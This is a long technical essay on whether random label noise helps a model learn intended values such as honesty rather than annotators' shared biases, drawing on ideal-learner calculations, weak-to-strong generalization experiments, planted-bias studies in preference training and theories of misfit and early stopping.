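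The developer with 50,000 labels at η = 0.1 could therefore get the same result by discarding most of them. Raising the noise rate to 0.3 leaves as much evidence as keeping about 9,600 of the original labels, which is well within the range of 158 to 15,800. Deleting labels requires no extra resources, and the developer can restore them if the model turns out too crude. The range is wider in absolute numbers at high noise rates, but only because both its limits rise.

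A recent study of reward models gives this picture limited support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far training may move the language model from its starting point. The same law fits when the labels are noisy. In their proof, noise leaves the upper limit on the improvement unchanged and only affects how closely a learner with limited data can approach it. But the large model both supplies the labels and defines the right answer, so the labels contain no systematic error that noise could hide.

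A penalty on complicated hypotheses widens the range, at least for the ideal learner, if the penalty grows with the dataset. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) studies a learner that picks the rule with the smallest total of bits needed to describe the rule and bits needed to list its errors, with the rule's bits multiplied by a weight. In the calculation above, a fixed weight multiplies both thresholds by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, Zhu and Srebro show that a weight growing as the square root of the number of labels protects against overfitting even when errors depend on the item. Such a weight squares both thresholds. Learning the labelling process then takes 10,000 times as many labels as learning the values, though at η = 0.1 learning the values takes about 25,000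 labels instead of 158.

### Cheap biases arrive with the values

The analysis so far treats the labelling process as a single block of 2,000 bits that the model learns either entirely or not at all. In practice, a model can learn the annotators' habits one at a time. A habit that takes c bits to describe and affects a share e of items becomes worth learning after c/(e·d) labels.

Suppose annotators' preference for unhedged replies accounts for the whole 5% and takes 20 bits to describe. Twenty bits can pick one concept out of about a million equally accessible ones, so this seems a reasonable length for a pretrained model that already has a concept of hedging. At η = 0.3, the learner adopts the habit after 20/(0.05 × 0.489) ≈ 818 labels, the same number it needs to learn the values. Both take 158 labels at η = 0.1 and 13,800 at η = 0.45. If the habit were even slightly shorter to describe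 or more common, the values alone would never be the most probable hypothesis at any number of labels. The growing penalty doesn't change this, since squaring two equal thresholds leaves them equal.

At η = 0.3, a model needs 81,800 labels to learn a 20-bit habit that affects only one item in 2,000, as many as it needed to learn the entire labelling process in the table. A limited number of labels, or noise that has the same effect, can therefore keep a model from learning rare quirks, but not the common, simple habits that worry Yudkowsky.

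The calculation also assumes the same noise rate everywhere, but preference data typically has more noise on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). One reason, given in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), is that annotators may split evenly between two replies either because the replies are about equally good or because one is much better but the difference takes effort to see. Learning which reply is better takes on the order of 1/(β²Δ²) labels, where Δ is the real difference in quality and β is how strongly it affects the annotators' choices. If β halves because annotators are less attentive, the learner needs four times as many labels.

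This could be a problem for learning honesty, because a reader can see at a glance whether a reply hedges but may need to do research to find out whether it is accurate. Suppose the noise rate is 0.45 on the pairs that separate honesty from the cruder concept, and 0.1 on the pairs where the preference for unhedged replies misleads annotators. Suppose also that both honesty and the cruder concept mispredict the labels on those misleading pairs, and that the learner knows both noise rates. Learning the values now takes 13,800 labels and learning the full labelling process takes 15,800, so the range between them has almost closed. The 20-bit habit takes only 158 labels, so the learner picks it up long before it learns what honesty is.

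If the two noise rates were swapped, the range would run from 158 labels to 1.38 million. So noise can widen the range if it falls mainly on the items where annotators share an error. A developer would have to know which items those are to add noise there, and would then do better to relabel them correctly. Even a few accurate labels may help, since *Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020) proves that combining them with many weak ones can speed up learning.

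### What the calculation leaves out

A real learner has to estimate the noise rate, which changes the result slightly. A learner that holds the values can then treat the annotators' shared errors as extra slips, so the values fit the labels better. The cruder concept's fit improves even more for the same reason. With the same description lengths in bits, the labelling process takes about 42 times as many labels as the values when there is no noise, 59 times at η = 0.1, 67 times at 0.3 and 68 times close to one half. Random noise therefore widens the range a little, by a factor of about 1.6 at most, but it still doesn't separate the values from the 20-bit habit.

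The ideal learner also has an exact description of the labelling process among its hypotheses. Real annotators may err in ways that none of a learner's hypotheses describe, and then even unlimited data may not lead it to the best available rule. Zhu and Srebro consider a learner that gives equal weight to the bits for the rule and the bits for its errors. They calculate that if the best rule mispredicts 10% of labels, this learner can in the worst case settle on one that mispredicts almost 28%. Their construction contains infinitely many bad rules, and one of them always fits the training labels so well that describing it takes fewer bits than listing the good rule's errors. If the noise is purely random, the learner eventually finds the best rule, but nobody can say in advance how many labels that will take.

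Nobody knows how many bits a pretrained model needs to encode honesty or a dislike of hedging, so the 20, 100 and 2,000 bits above could each be far off. Neural networks also adjust their weights step by step instead of comparing complete hypotheses, so they may miss a rule that an ideal learner would find, or learn rules in a different order.

Developers also often train on the same labels several times. A Bayesian learner still counts each label once, but a network that sees the same slip on every pass can memorise it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns that reward models tend to do this, and that later training on their scores amplifies the errors. For a network, 50,000 noisy labels may therefore not be equivalent to 9,600 cleaner ones. Memorising slips could make the noisy set worse, or it could help by using up capacity that would otherwise go into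 learning the annotators' habits. The calculation can't show which effect is larger.

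## Does noise stop a model from copying its labeller in experiments?

Experimental results mostly match the calculation for an ideal learner. Random errors slow a model's learning but rarely make it learn the wrong thing, and adding them to biased labels hasn't stopped models from learning the bias.

### Random labels alone

The handwritten-digits result that Simplicia cites in Davis's dialogue comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), published well before today's language models. The researchers gave each training image its correct label once, then added copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a small network still recognised 91% of new digits. Some random labels are correct by chance, so about 11 in every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small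 photographs in ten categories, a larger network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

The number of labels needed grew about as fast as the theory of random noise predicts. To recognise 90% of digits, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. The total therefore rose from 22,000 labels to 510,000, a factor of 23. If the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the signal in each label, as it is with two options, the factor should be about 21.

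Priebe, Huang and colleagues later proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) that, with unlimited data, some kinds of network reach the best possible accuracy as long as the rate of uniformly random label errors is below a theoretical limit. For ten categories, that limit is 90%.

None of these experiments tests systematic error. Rolnick and colleagues did try noise in which one wrong category came up more often than the others, but the wrong labels depended only on which digit an image showed, not on the particular image. They didn't test mistakes like an annotator calling every slanted 7 a 1, which would leave most 7s with the right label but every slanted 7 with the wrong one.

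### Real mistakes and simulated ones

People's mistakes are often more like the slanted 7s. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) measures how much this matters for a model that learns to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. It uses six flawed sets of labels for the same 5,885 sentences, including sets from experts, crowdworkers and a language model. For each set, the researchers also generated artificial errors that confused the same categories about equally often but fell on random words. In one example, crowdworkers understandably mislabel "Swiss" as a location, while the simulation labels "Grand Prix" as one.

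A model trained on correct labels scored 94.0 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed and spurious names. Training on the experts' labels, which had a noise level of 5.5%, lowered the score to 89.8, while simulated errors at 5.9% lowered it only to 93.7. Across all six sets, real errors lowered the score by an average of 2.5 points more than simulated ones, though simulated errors lowered it more in one set, made with automatic rules.

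The difference between simulated and real errors was clearer during training. Merdjanovska and colleagues trained models on flawed labels for 100 passes over the data and compared their answers with both the flawed labels and the correct ones. With simulated errors, the models matched the correct labels better at first and memorised the errors later. Wentworth's proposal depends on a stage like this, in which a model has learned what the labels are about but not how they go wrong. There was no such stage with real errors. The models matched the flawed labels better from the beginning, probably because real errors have patterns that a model can learn.

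### A small model as the annotator

To find out whether a model can do better than its annotator, researchers need an annotator with natural errors and a separate set of correct answers. In Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a team at OpenAI used a small language model as the annotator. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset. This is the *weak supervisor*.
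2. Have the weak supervisor label the other half, mistakes included, and train a larger pretrained model on those labels. This is the *strong student*.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the best accuracy it can reach.

The main measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (best accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

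A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. In a side experiment with images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image-recognition network that is right 56.6% of the time. A stronger model was right 74.9% of the time when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. It recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 0.42.

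The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

| Task | What the student predicts | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | yes-or-no answers about science, common sense, ethics and other subjects | above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
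| Chess puzzles | the best next move | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and above 0.4 for some pairs close in size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | which reply people preferred | usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, so training on flawed labels doesn't just produce a copy of the labeller. Burns and colleagues had hoped for this because a pretrained model may already be able to do a task and only need the labels to show which task it is. But they point out that if a student fitted an unlimited number of labels, it would imitate its supervisor perfectly and its PGR would be 0. Their students saw a limited number of labels, and on some tasks accuracy peaked partway through training and then fell.

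Reward modelling, the task closest to how developers teach values, gave the worst results. Even a high PGR there would not show whether a model had learned the values or the annotators, because the "correct" labels for this task are people's choices between replies. A student that closed the whole gap would also have learned the annotators' preference for unhedged replies.

### How much do students copy?

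Burns and colleagues also measured how often students agreed with their supervisors on new items. Agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means the student was repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of items, a student that is always right will agree with it on exactly those 70%, and a student can agree more often only by sharing some of its mistakes.

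Larger students agreed less with their supervisor, however, and the trend was strongest on items the supervisor had got wrong. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to fit its supervisor's mistakes and the training objective favours doing so. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least when labels are limited.

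If that is right, the amount of copying should depend on how easily the student can predict the errors. The researchers tested this with artificial supervisors. They ran a mid-sized language model over every item in SciQ, a set of science questions with proposed answers to mark right or wrong, and recorded the model's internal activations, a long list of numbers for each item. They then trained simple linear classifiers on these lists to act as supervisor and student. The supervisor could use only the first part of each list, while the student could use all of it, so the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest.

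Students trained on about 13,000 labels from such a supervisor did little better than the supervisor, and they agreed with it far more often than it was right. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels, because the random errors, unlike the supervisor's, had no pattern that a student could learn.

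### Six kinds of error at the same accuracy

Real errors usually fall somewhere between fully reproducible and random, so Burns and colleagues compared six kinds on several language benchmarks. In every case, the share of wrong labels was equal to a weak supervisor's actual error rate. The wrong labels fell on:

- the items that the weak supervisor really got wrong
- random items
- the items with the longest text
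- the items with the shortest text
- the items on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
- the items on which that strong model was most confidently right

PGR varied widely between the six. Students trained on random errors often kept improving until the end of training. Those trained on the weak supervisor's own errors often improved at first and then started to copy them. Students started copying much sooner when the errors fell on the longest items.

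The rule "the label is wrong if the text is long" is very short, like "annotators prefer replies that don't hedge". A learner should therefore pick up this kind of error early, according to the ideal-learner calculation, and these students did. The researchers warn against taking comfort from the results with random noise. They write that it is easy to choose errors that students will ignore, but that results with such errors are weak evidence of what happens when people supervise more capable systems.

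They also made imitation as easy as possible by adding a sentence to every item that stated the supervisor's label, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. Even a training method that reinforces students' own answers, and normally recovers about 80% of the gap, recovered less than 5% on average. The students had the same pretrained knowledge as before, but now had a simpler way to match the labels.

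This is an extreme case, because in practice the text of an item doesn't include the annotator's verdict. But a model that could work out the verdict almost as easily as read it might behave similarly.

### Adding noise on purpose

Two experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* come close to testing Wentworth's proposal directly, because they add random noise to labels that already contain systematic errors.

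In one experiment with the linear classifiers, Burns and colleagues took a supervisor that could see the first 300 activations and randomly flipped varying shares of its labels. Students trained on these labels had close to the original supervisor's accuracy. So they recovered from the random flips but still learned the supervisor's verdicts, including its mistakes. If the noise had hidden those mistakes, the students should have been clearly more accurate than the supervisor.

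However, the experiment leaves out the head start that Wentworth expects pretraining to give the intended concept. A linear classifier has no initial bias towards right answers over the supervisor's answers, and here the supervisor's rule was probably simpler because it used fewer activations. In terms of the thresholds calculated earlier, the labelling process may have had a shorter description than the truth, which would leave no usable range of noise.

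The other experiment used language models, which do have that head start. The researchers added random noise to a weak supervisor's labels before training student models on them. The noise made the students reproduce the supervisor's labels less well, especially early in training, but it did not improve their final performance.

They describe this in one sentence, with no figures, among methods they tried only briefly and say they did not tune carefully. A different amount of noise might have worked better. Still, the result is what we would expect if noise makes both the correct answers and the mistakes harder to learn. It also shows that less agreement with a supervisor isn't necessarily progress, since the student may just have learned less.

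### A planted bias in preference data

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, used people's preferences between replies, which neither of the previous experiments did. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. In some runs they flipped preference labels at random, and in others they chose which labels to flip by the length of the replies, so that the data favoured shorter ones. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly, where 50% is chance.

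| Training method | Flips | None | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO | by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO | random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO | by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO | random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| GAPO | by length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

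With ordinary DPO, flipping one label in ten at random lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point. Choosing the same number of flips by length lowered it by 11.6 points, leaving the model barely better than chance. If the test pairs resemble the training pairs, a model that copied the planted errors exactly and changed nothing else could lose at most 10 points. The trained model may therefore have also applied "shorter is better" to pairs whose labels were correct. The figures fluctuate by a couple of points (DPO scores higher with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%), so the loss beyond 10 points could be random variation, but the difference between losing 1 point and losing 11.6 is much too large to explain that way.

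Dr. DPO is a variant of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels, and it handles random flips well. But when 20% of labels are flipped according to response length, it does worse than both random guessing and ordinary DPO. A method that protects against random errors can therefore increase the damage from a bias that annotators share.

GAPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, gives less weight to pairs whose ranking weakens sharply when the model's weights change slightly. It is the most robust method overall, but when 20% of the labels are flipped, it still loses 8.5 points if the flips are based on length, compared with 1.9 if they are random.

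All these scores use the original annotators' choices as the correct answers. They therefore show how well each method resists a bias that researchers added, but not whether any method removes the biases the annotators already had.

### When the supervisor's own training was lopsided

A supervisor can also acquire a systematic error from its own training data. In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model trained to tell them apart may rely partly on the background and do badly on a cow in a desert. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines whether a strong student can still outperform such a supervisor.

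They prove that in a simplified linear model, the student can always beat its supervisor, given enough labels, if unusual items like the cow in the desert make up the same share of the student's data as of the supervisor's. If the shares differ, the student may fail however many labels it gets, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. In their model, the supervisor's errors average out best over the mix of items it learned from.

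The researchers then tested this on four image collections. In one, only 5% of the original training pictures show a bird against an untypical background. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, students outperformed it if their own images were equally unbalanced. This advantage shrank as the researchers made the students' images more balanced.

That is the reverse of what usually happens, since balanced data is a standard remedy for this kind of bias. But here the biased supervisor also labels the extra images, and presumably gets many of them wrong. The same could happen with honesty. If a developer collected more pairs in which one reply admits doubt, but had the same annotators label them, most of the new labels would repeat the annotators' mistake.

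Liu and colleagues retrained the student only on the images it was most confident about, using an objective that penalises disagreement with the labels less heavily. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor was biased and the student's images were balanced, the confident subset contained fewer of the unusual images. The method therefore works partly by dropping the images that the supervisor was most likely to mislabel. Random noise can't remove those images selectively, because it damages good and bad labels alike.

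### What pretraining contributes

The evidence better supports another part of Wentworth's argument, his reliance on pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the reward-modelling experiment with open models saved at 154 points during pretraining for Pythia-6.9B and 317 for OLMo-7B. The supervisors were models with about a billion parameters, and the labels concerned helpfulness and harmlessness.

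Early in pretraining, students did worse than their supervisors, which for Pythia meant roughly the first 15 saved versions. Later versions overtook the supervisor, and eventually further pretraining stopped helping. Students also did better when a linear classifier could read the right answers from the pretrained model's activations. For Pythia on one of the two datasets, how well the classifier could do this accounted for about 90% of the variation in students' results. Apparently, a model can learn the intended distinction from flawed labels only if that distinction is already easy to find in its activations.

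Pretraining didn't make the supervisor's errors harmless, however. In Yao and colleagues' mathematical model, the limit on the student's error includes a term that depends on the bias in the supervisor's labels, and longer training doesn't reduce it. In simulations, students with a good starting point quickly overtook the supervisor, but with much longer training their error slowly rose back towards the supervisor's level.

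An ideal learner with a usable range would also learn the truth first and the labeller's errors later. These students went through the first stage without added noise, and the result then depended on how long training continued.

### Are small models good stand-ins for people?

In most of these experiments, the annotator is a model, and Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their results too optimistic. Language models learn to predict human writing, and future ones will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. They get no comparable training in predicting a smaller model's mistakes. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors might therefore reverse when the annotators are people. The tasks that include the supervisor's verdict in the text show what could happen if predicting the annotator became trivial.

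Another reason for caution is that, in Liu and colleagues' theory, a student improves less on its supervisor when the two represent the misleading feature in similar ways. A language model trained on human writing may well represent hedging much as human annotators do.

Burns and colleagues also note that the pretraining data probably contained questions similar to those in their benchmarks, which would make the right answers unusually easy to bring out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this, because the stronger image model was pretrained without category labels and still recovered about 42% of the gap. But the team didn't train a language model against any of their reward models, so they couldn't observe whether doing so would amplify the errors that students had copied. As one check, they suggest replacing the small models with people who know much less than the student, such as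 eight- and nine-year-olds.

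## Which labelling errors does a model take over, and what reduces them?

When Burns and colleagues trained student models on equally inaccurate labels, the students reproduced some kinds of error but not others. For linear models, a short calculation shows exactly which errors a student reproduces.

### Inherited and filtered error

Suppose annotators rate single replies for honesty, and each rating g is the right score f plus an error e, so g = f + e. The student model predicts ratings with a weighted sum of features, which are properties it can detect in a reply. Training picks the weights that minimize the average squared difference between its predictions and the ratings.

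Some of the error is a weighted sum of the student's features. The student *inherits* this part, learning it together with the right score. The rest of the error is uncorrelated with every feature, so no choice of weights would bring the student closer to it, and the student *filters* it out.

For a numerical example, let every property of a reply be +1 or −1, equally often and independently of the others. The right score is simply the reply's honesty, h. Annotators also favour unhedged replies (u) and replies that resemble a certain school textbook (t):

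g = h + 0.5u + 0.5t

The annotators' mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A student with features for honesty and hedging, but none for the textbook, learns h + 0.5u and has an error of 0.25. If it also had a textbook feature, it would reproduce the ratings perfectly, and its error would rise to 0.5, the same as the annotators'.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to its *misfit*, the mean squared distance between its answers and the labels it learned from. If the student can represent the right answers and has unlimited data, its squared error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit. For a linear student, the improvement equals the misfit, and both are the squared size of the filtered part, which is 0.25 here. This equality follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The student's answers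 are the closest point to the labels among all the answers it could give, so the line from the labels to the student's answers meets that set at a right angle. The right answers also lie in the set, so the supervisor's squared error is the sum of the misfit and the student's squared error.

The result still holds, with extra error terms, when data is limited or the student can only approximate the right answers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend it to the loss that developers normally use for classification in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*.

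A developer can measure misfit without any correct labels, and so estimate how much the student has improved on its annotators. But misfit does not measure the error the student inherits from them. If the annotators in the example added 5u instead of 0.5u, the student would learn h + 5u and its misfit would still be 0.25.

The linear case also explains why adding random noise to biased labels achieved so little in the experiments. Random flips shrink the right answer and the inherited error by the same proportion.

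### Equally accurate supervisors, different students

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness, because only part of its error reaches the student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5. The student can't fully represent the right answers, so it would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels.

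| | Error the student can represent | Error it can't represent | Supervisors' error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Second case | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

In general, the student's improvement over its supervisors equals the supervisor error it filters out minus the error from the part of the right answers it can't represent. This is 4 − 2 = 2 in the first case, so the student does better than its supervisors, and 1 − 2 = −1 in the second, so it does worse.

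Li and Cai prove that giving the most weight to the most accurate annotators, which is the usual approach, can leave a model with many times more avoidable error than the best weighting would, with no upper limit on the ratio. The worst results come from neglecting an annotator who makes large errors that the model would have filtered out. For example, an annotator who is oddly attached to an old textbook may be more useful than a more accurate one who simply dislikes hedging. Telling such annotators apart generally requires some correct labels.

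### Why doesn't a capable student copy everything?

Large language models often outperform their supervisors, even though they can represent a vast range of patterns in text. The linear account, taken literally, implies that a student able to represent every error will copy them all, and theorists disagree about why these models don't.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student model corrects a labelling mistake when copying it would cause other mistakes. They assume *expansion*, which means that wrongly labelled items have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. If a student usually treats neighbours alike, copying the wrong label would make it contradict the correct labels nearby, so it fits the labels better by ignoring the mistake.

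In one example, a crude rule labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student model that only counts words can match these labels perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, but then it learns nothing about other texts. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of whole sentences does better than the rule and performs reasonably well on texts that contain neither word.

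Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put more weight on *regularisation*, which means discouraging a model from fitting its training data too closely, for instance with a penalty on large weights. They identify three ways for a student to win:

- The supervisor's own penalty was too weak, so it fitted noise in its training data. A student with a suitable penalty can remove some of that noise. If the supervisor's penalty was already at or above the best level, a student with the same type of penalty never does better.
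- The student's penalty suits the task better, because it falls more lightly on the features that matter. Such a student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty of the ordinary type.
- The task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part that many tasks share. The student learns the easy part from the supervisor and already knows the hard part from pretraining.

With regularisation, a student can also learn a more accurate score from a wrong label than from a correct one. In an example from Li and Cai, a student halves every label it is trained on. If the right score is 1, it learns 0.5 from a correct label and 1 from a wrong label of 2.

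*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student needs neither pretraining nor great ability to beat its supervisor. Both are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and the student differs mainly in having more units. However, the student needs early stopping, because it reproduces the supervisor's mistakes if training runs to the end. Pretraining matters more in the model of Yao and colleagues, which involves a harder kind of concept. In that model, a student that starts from random weights learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels.

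Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate how these networks learn over time. After training for a time T, a very wide student has absorbed a share

1 − e^(−ψT)

of each pattern in the supervisor's answers, where ψ measures how strongly the student's features express that pattern. It picks up prominent patterns quickly and obscure ones slowly, so stopping at the right moment keeps most of the obscure errors out. There is a limit to what this can achieve. With the target scaled to size 1, the student's error can't fall below the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 allows an error of 0.01 at best.

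*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without the differences in treatment that all these accounts include. Its student and supervisor are identical linear models trained in the same way, without a penalty or early stopping. The student outperforms the supervisor if the number of labels falls within an intermediate range (sometimes two separate ranges). It misses the signal if there are too few labels and inherits the supervisor's noise if there are too many.

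This resembles Wentworth's usable range, except that it depends on the number of labels rather than on noise. Limiting the labels isn't always best, though. When Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student more features than its supervisor, the number of features can become the limiting factor, and extra labels then help. They also cite a large study of language models in which adding labels from a weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage.

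### What the theories predict for simple biases

The theories agree much better about errors that the student can easily represent. None gives much reason to expect the student to remove them.

The annotators' preference for unhedged replies probably violates expansion, which requires mislabelled pairs to have correctly labelled neighbours. If one confident false reply fools annotators, its confident paraphrases probably will too. A reward model that already has a feature for hedging can then fit the wrong labels with little effect on how well it fits the other pairs, as the student that counted words could.

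Regularisation mainly removes patterns that need large weights, so it does little against a pattern based on a prominent feature, which needs only a small one. Moniri and Hassani's third mechanism could even make the error worse, because "prefer the unhedged reply" looks very much like an easy, task-specific part for the student to learn from its supervisor. Limiting the number of labels also helps little, as the calculation for an ideal learner showed.

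As an illustration with invented values, suppose that in the formula for learning over time, ψ is 1 for honesty, 0.01 for the textbook quirk and 2 for the preference for unhedged replies. Stopping at T = 5 works well against the quirk, since the student has absorbed 99% of honesty and only 5% of the quirk. But by then it has also absorbed more than 99.9% of the preference for unhedged replies. Stopping at T = 1 doesn't solve the problem, since the student would have absorbed 86% of that preference and only 63% of honesty.

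Experiments with small models as supervisors can't settle whether human biases are this prominent in a language model, because people's mistakes may be easier for a student model to predict than a small model's.

### Stopping before the student copies

Students often start copying their supervisor's errors partway through training. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen all the data once. Overfitting by memorising individual examples usually takes several passes through the data, so these students were probably learning the supervisor's general tendencies. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

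The researchers estimated how much copying the supervisor's errors hurt the students by checking them against correct labels throughout training and picking the best moment to stop. On reward modelling, this raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points compared with training to the end. On the language tasks, the gain was about 15 points compared with training to the end, and about 10 compared with stopping when agreement with the supervisor's labels was highest. The true gains may be slightly smaller, because picking the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the result.

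The researchers call this "cheating", since anyone with enough correct labels could train on them. But a developer might have a small set of *trusted labels*, made carefully enough to represent the intended values, and use them only to decide when to stop training. Ordinary labels don't work for this, because the reward model in the honesty example matches more of them as it moves from honesty to the annotators' habits. On 300 carefully checked pairs, a model that had learned honesty would make no mistakes, while one that had learned the annotators' habits would make about 12.

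The best time to stop training also depends on what the model is supposed to learn. Oliveira and Paquette show that when a target has both simple and complicated parts, the best stopping times for those parts can conflict, so that no single time gives the full benefit of early stopping. Honesty may well be such a target. A model could learn early on that inventing a source is dishonest, but need much longer to learn that a true statement can mislead by leaving something out. If it picks up the annotators' dislike of hedging in between, the developer has to either stop before the model learns about misleading omissions or accept the bias.

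Burns and colleagues got no significant improvement from other ways of regularising the student: stronger penalties on the weights, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, or restricting how the weights could change. This is surprising, given how much the theories rely on regularisation. The researchers note that their students were already bad at fitting the supervisors' labels, so these methods might matter more for students that can fit them well.

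Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when around 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70–80% were. Training a chain of progressively larger models, each on labels from the previous one, helped a good deal in chess, only slightly on the language tasks in preliminary experiments, and not at all in reward modelling.

For reward modelling, the best method was to train the student further on the text of the dataset, without the preference labels, before training it on the supervisor's labels. Combining this with early stopping based on correct labels gave results comparable to those on the other tasks. The researchers explain such gains by saying that a student learns the intended distinction more easily if that distinction already stands out in its representation of the data.

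### Training a student on its own answers

The most effective method on the language tasks was an *auxiliary confidence loss*. It rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, including those that contradict the supervisor. For a yes-or-no question, the student normally trains towards the supervisor's probability of "yes", w. With the confidence loss, it trains towards

(1 − α) × w + α × ŝ

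where ŝ is the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1, and α is the weight on that answer. The weight starts at zero, so that the student first learns from the supervisor what the task is. Over the first fifth of training it rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and a large student gives it 0.3. Ordinary training would pull the student up towards 0.8. Here, the student's answer is rounded to 0, and with α = 0.75 the new target is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so training makes the student more confident in its "no". To stop the student from drifting towards one answer for everything, the researchers adjusted the cut-off for rounding so that half of each batch counted as "yes". They could do this because their datasets had about equal numbers of each answer. The adjustment made little difference on most tasks but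 a significant one on a few.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student also copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases it agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it was trained on. Stopping training at the best moment added about 5 points, compared with 15 without the loss.

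The method had limits in the same study. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it helped little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size. It also did poorly on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. The balancing step is practical only for questions with a few possible answers. When the researchers wrote the supervisor's verdict into every question, the confidence loss helped on several tasks but failed on most.

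These failures make sense, because the loss has no independent source of correct answers. As α rises, it strengthens whichever answer the student already favours. That helps if the student's pretrained knowledge outweighs the supervisor's mistake early in training, but the student may already have learned a simple bias by then. Suppose annotators prefer the false reply "Yes, it prevents colds" nine times in ten, and a large student so far gives that preference a probability of 0.6. Ordinary training would take the student to 0.9. With α at 0.75, the confidence loss sets a target of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 = 0.975, which makes the student more certain of the false reply than the annotators were.

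## How noisy are real value labels, and how much of the noise is random?

Human annotators' labels are messier than those simulated with small models and planted errors. Annotators often disagree with each other, and some of this disagreement weakens the labels much as random errors would. They also share mistakes, which agreement rates don't reveal.

### How often do annotators agree?

Two people who guess at random between two replies will agree half the time, so researchers usually correct agreement for chance. Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha all have the form

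1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

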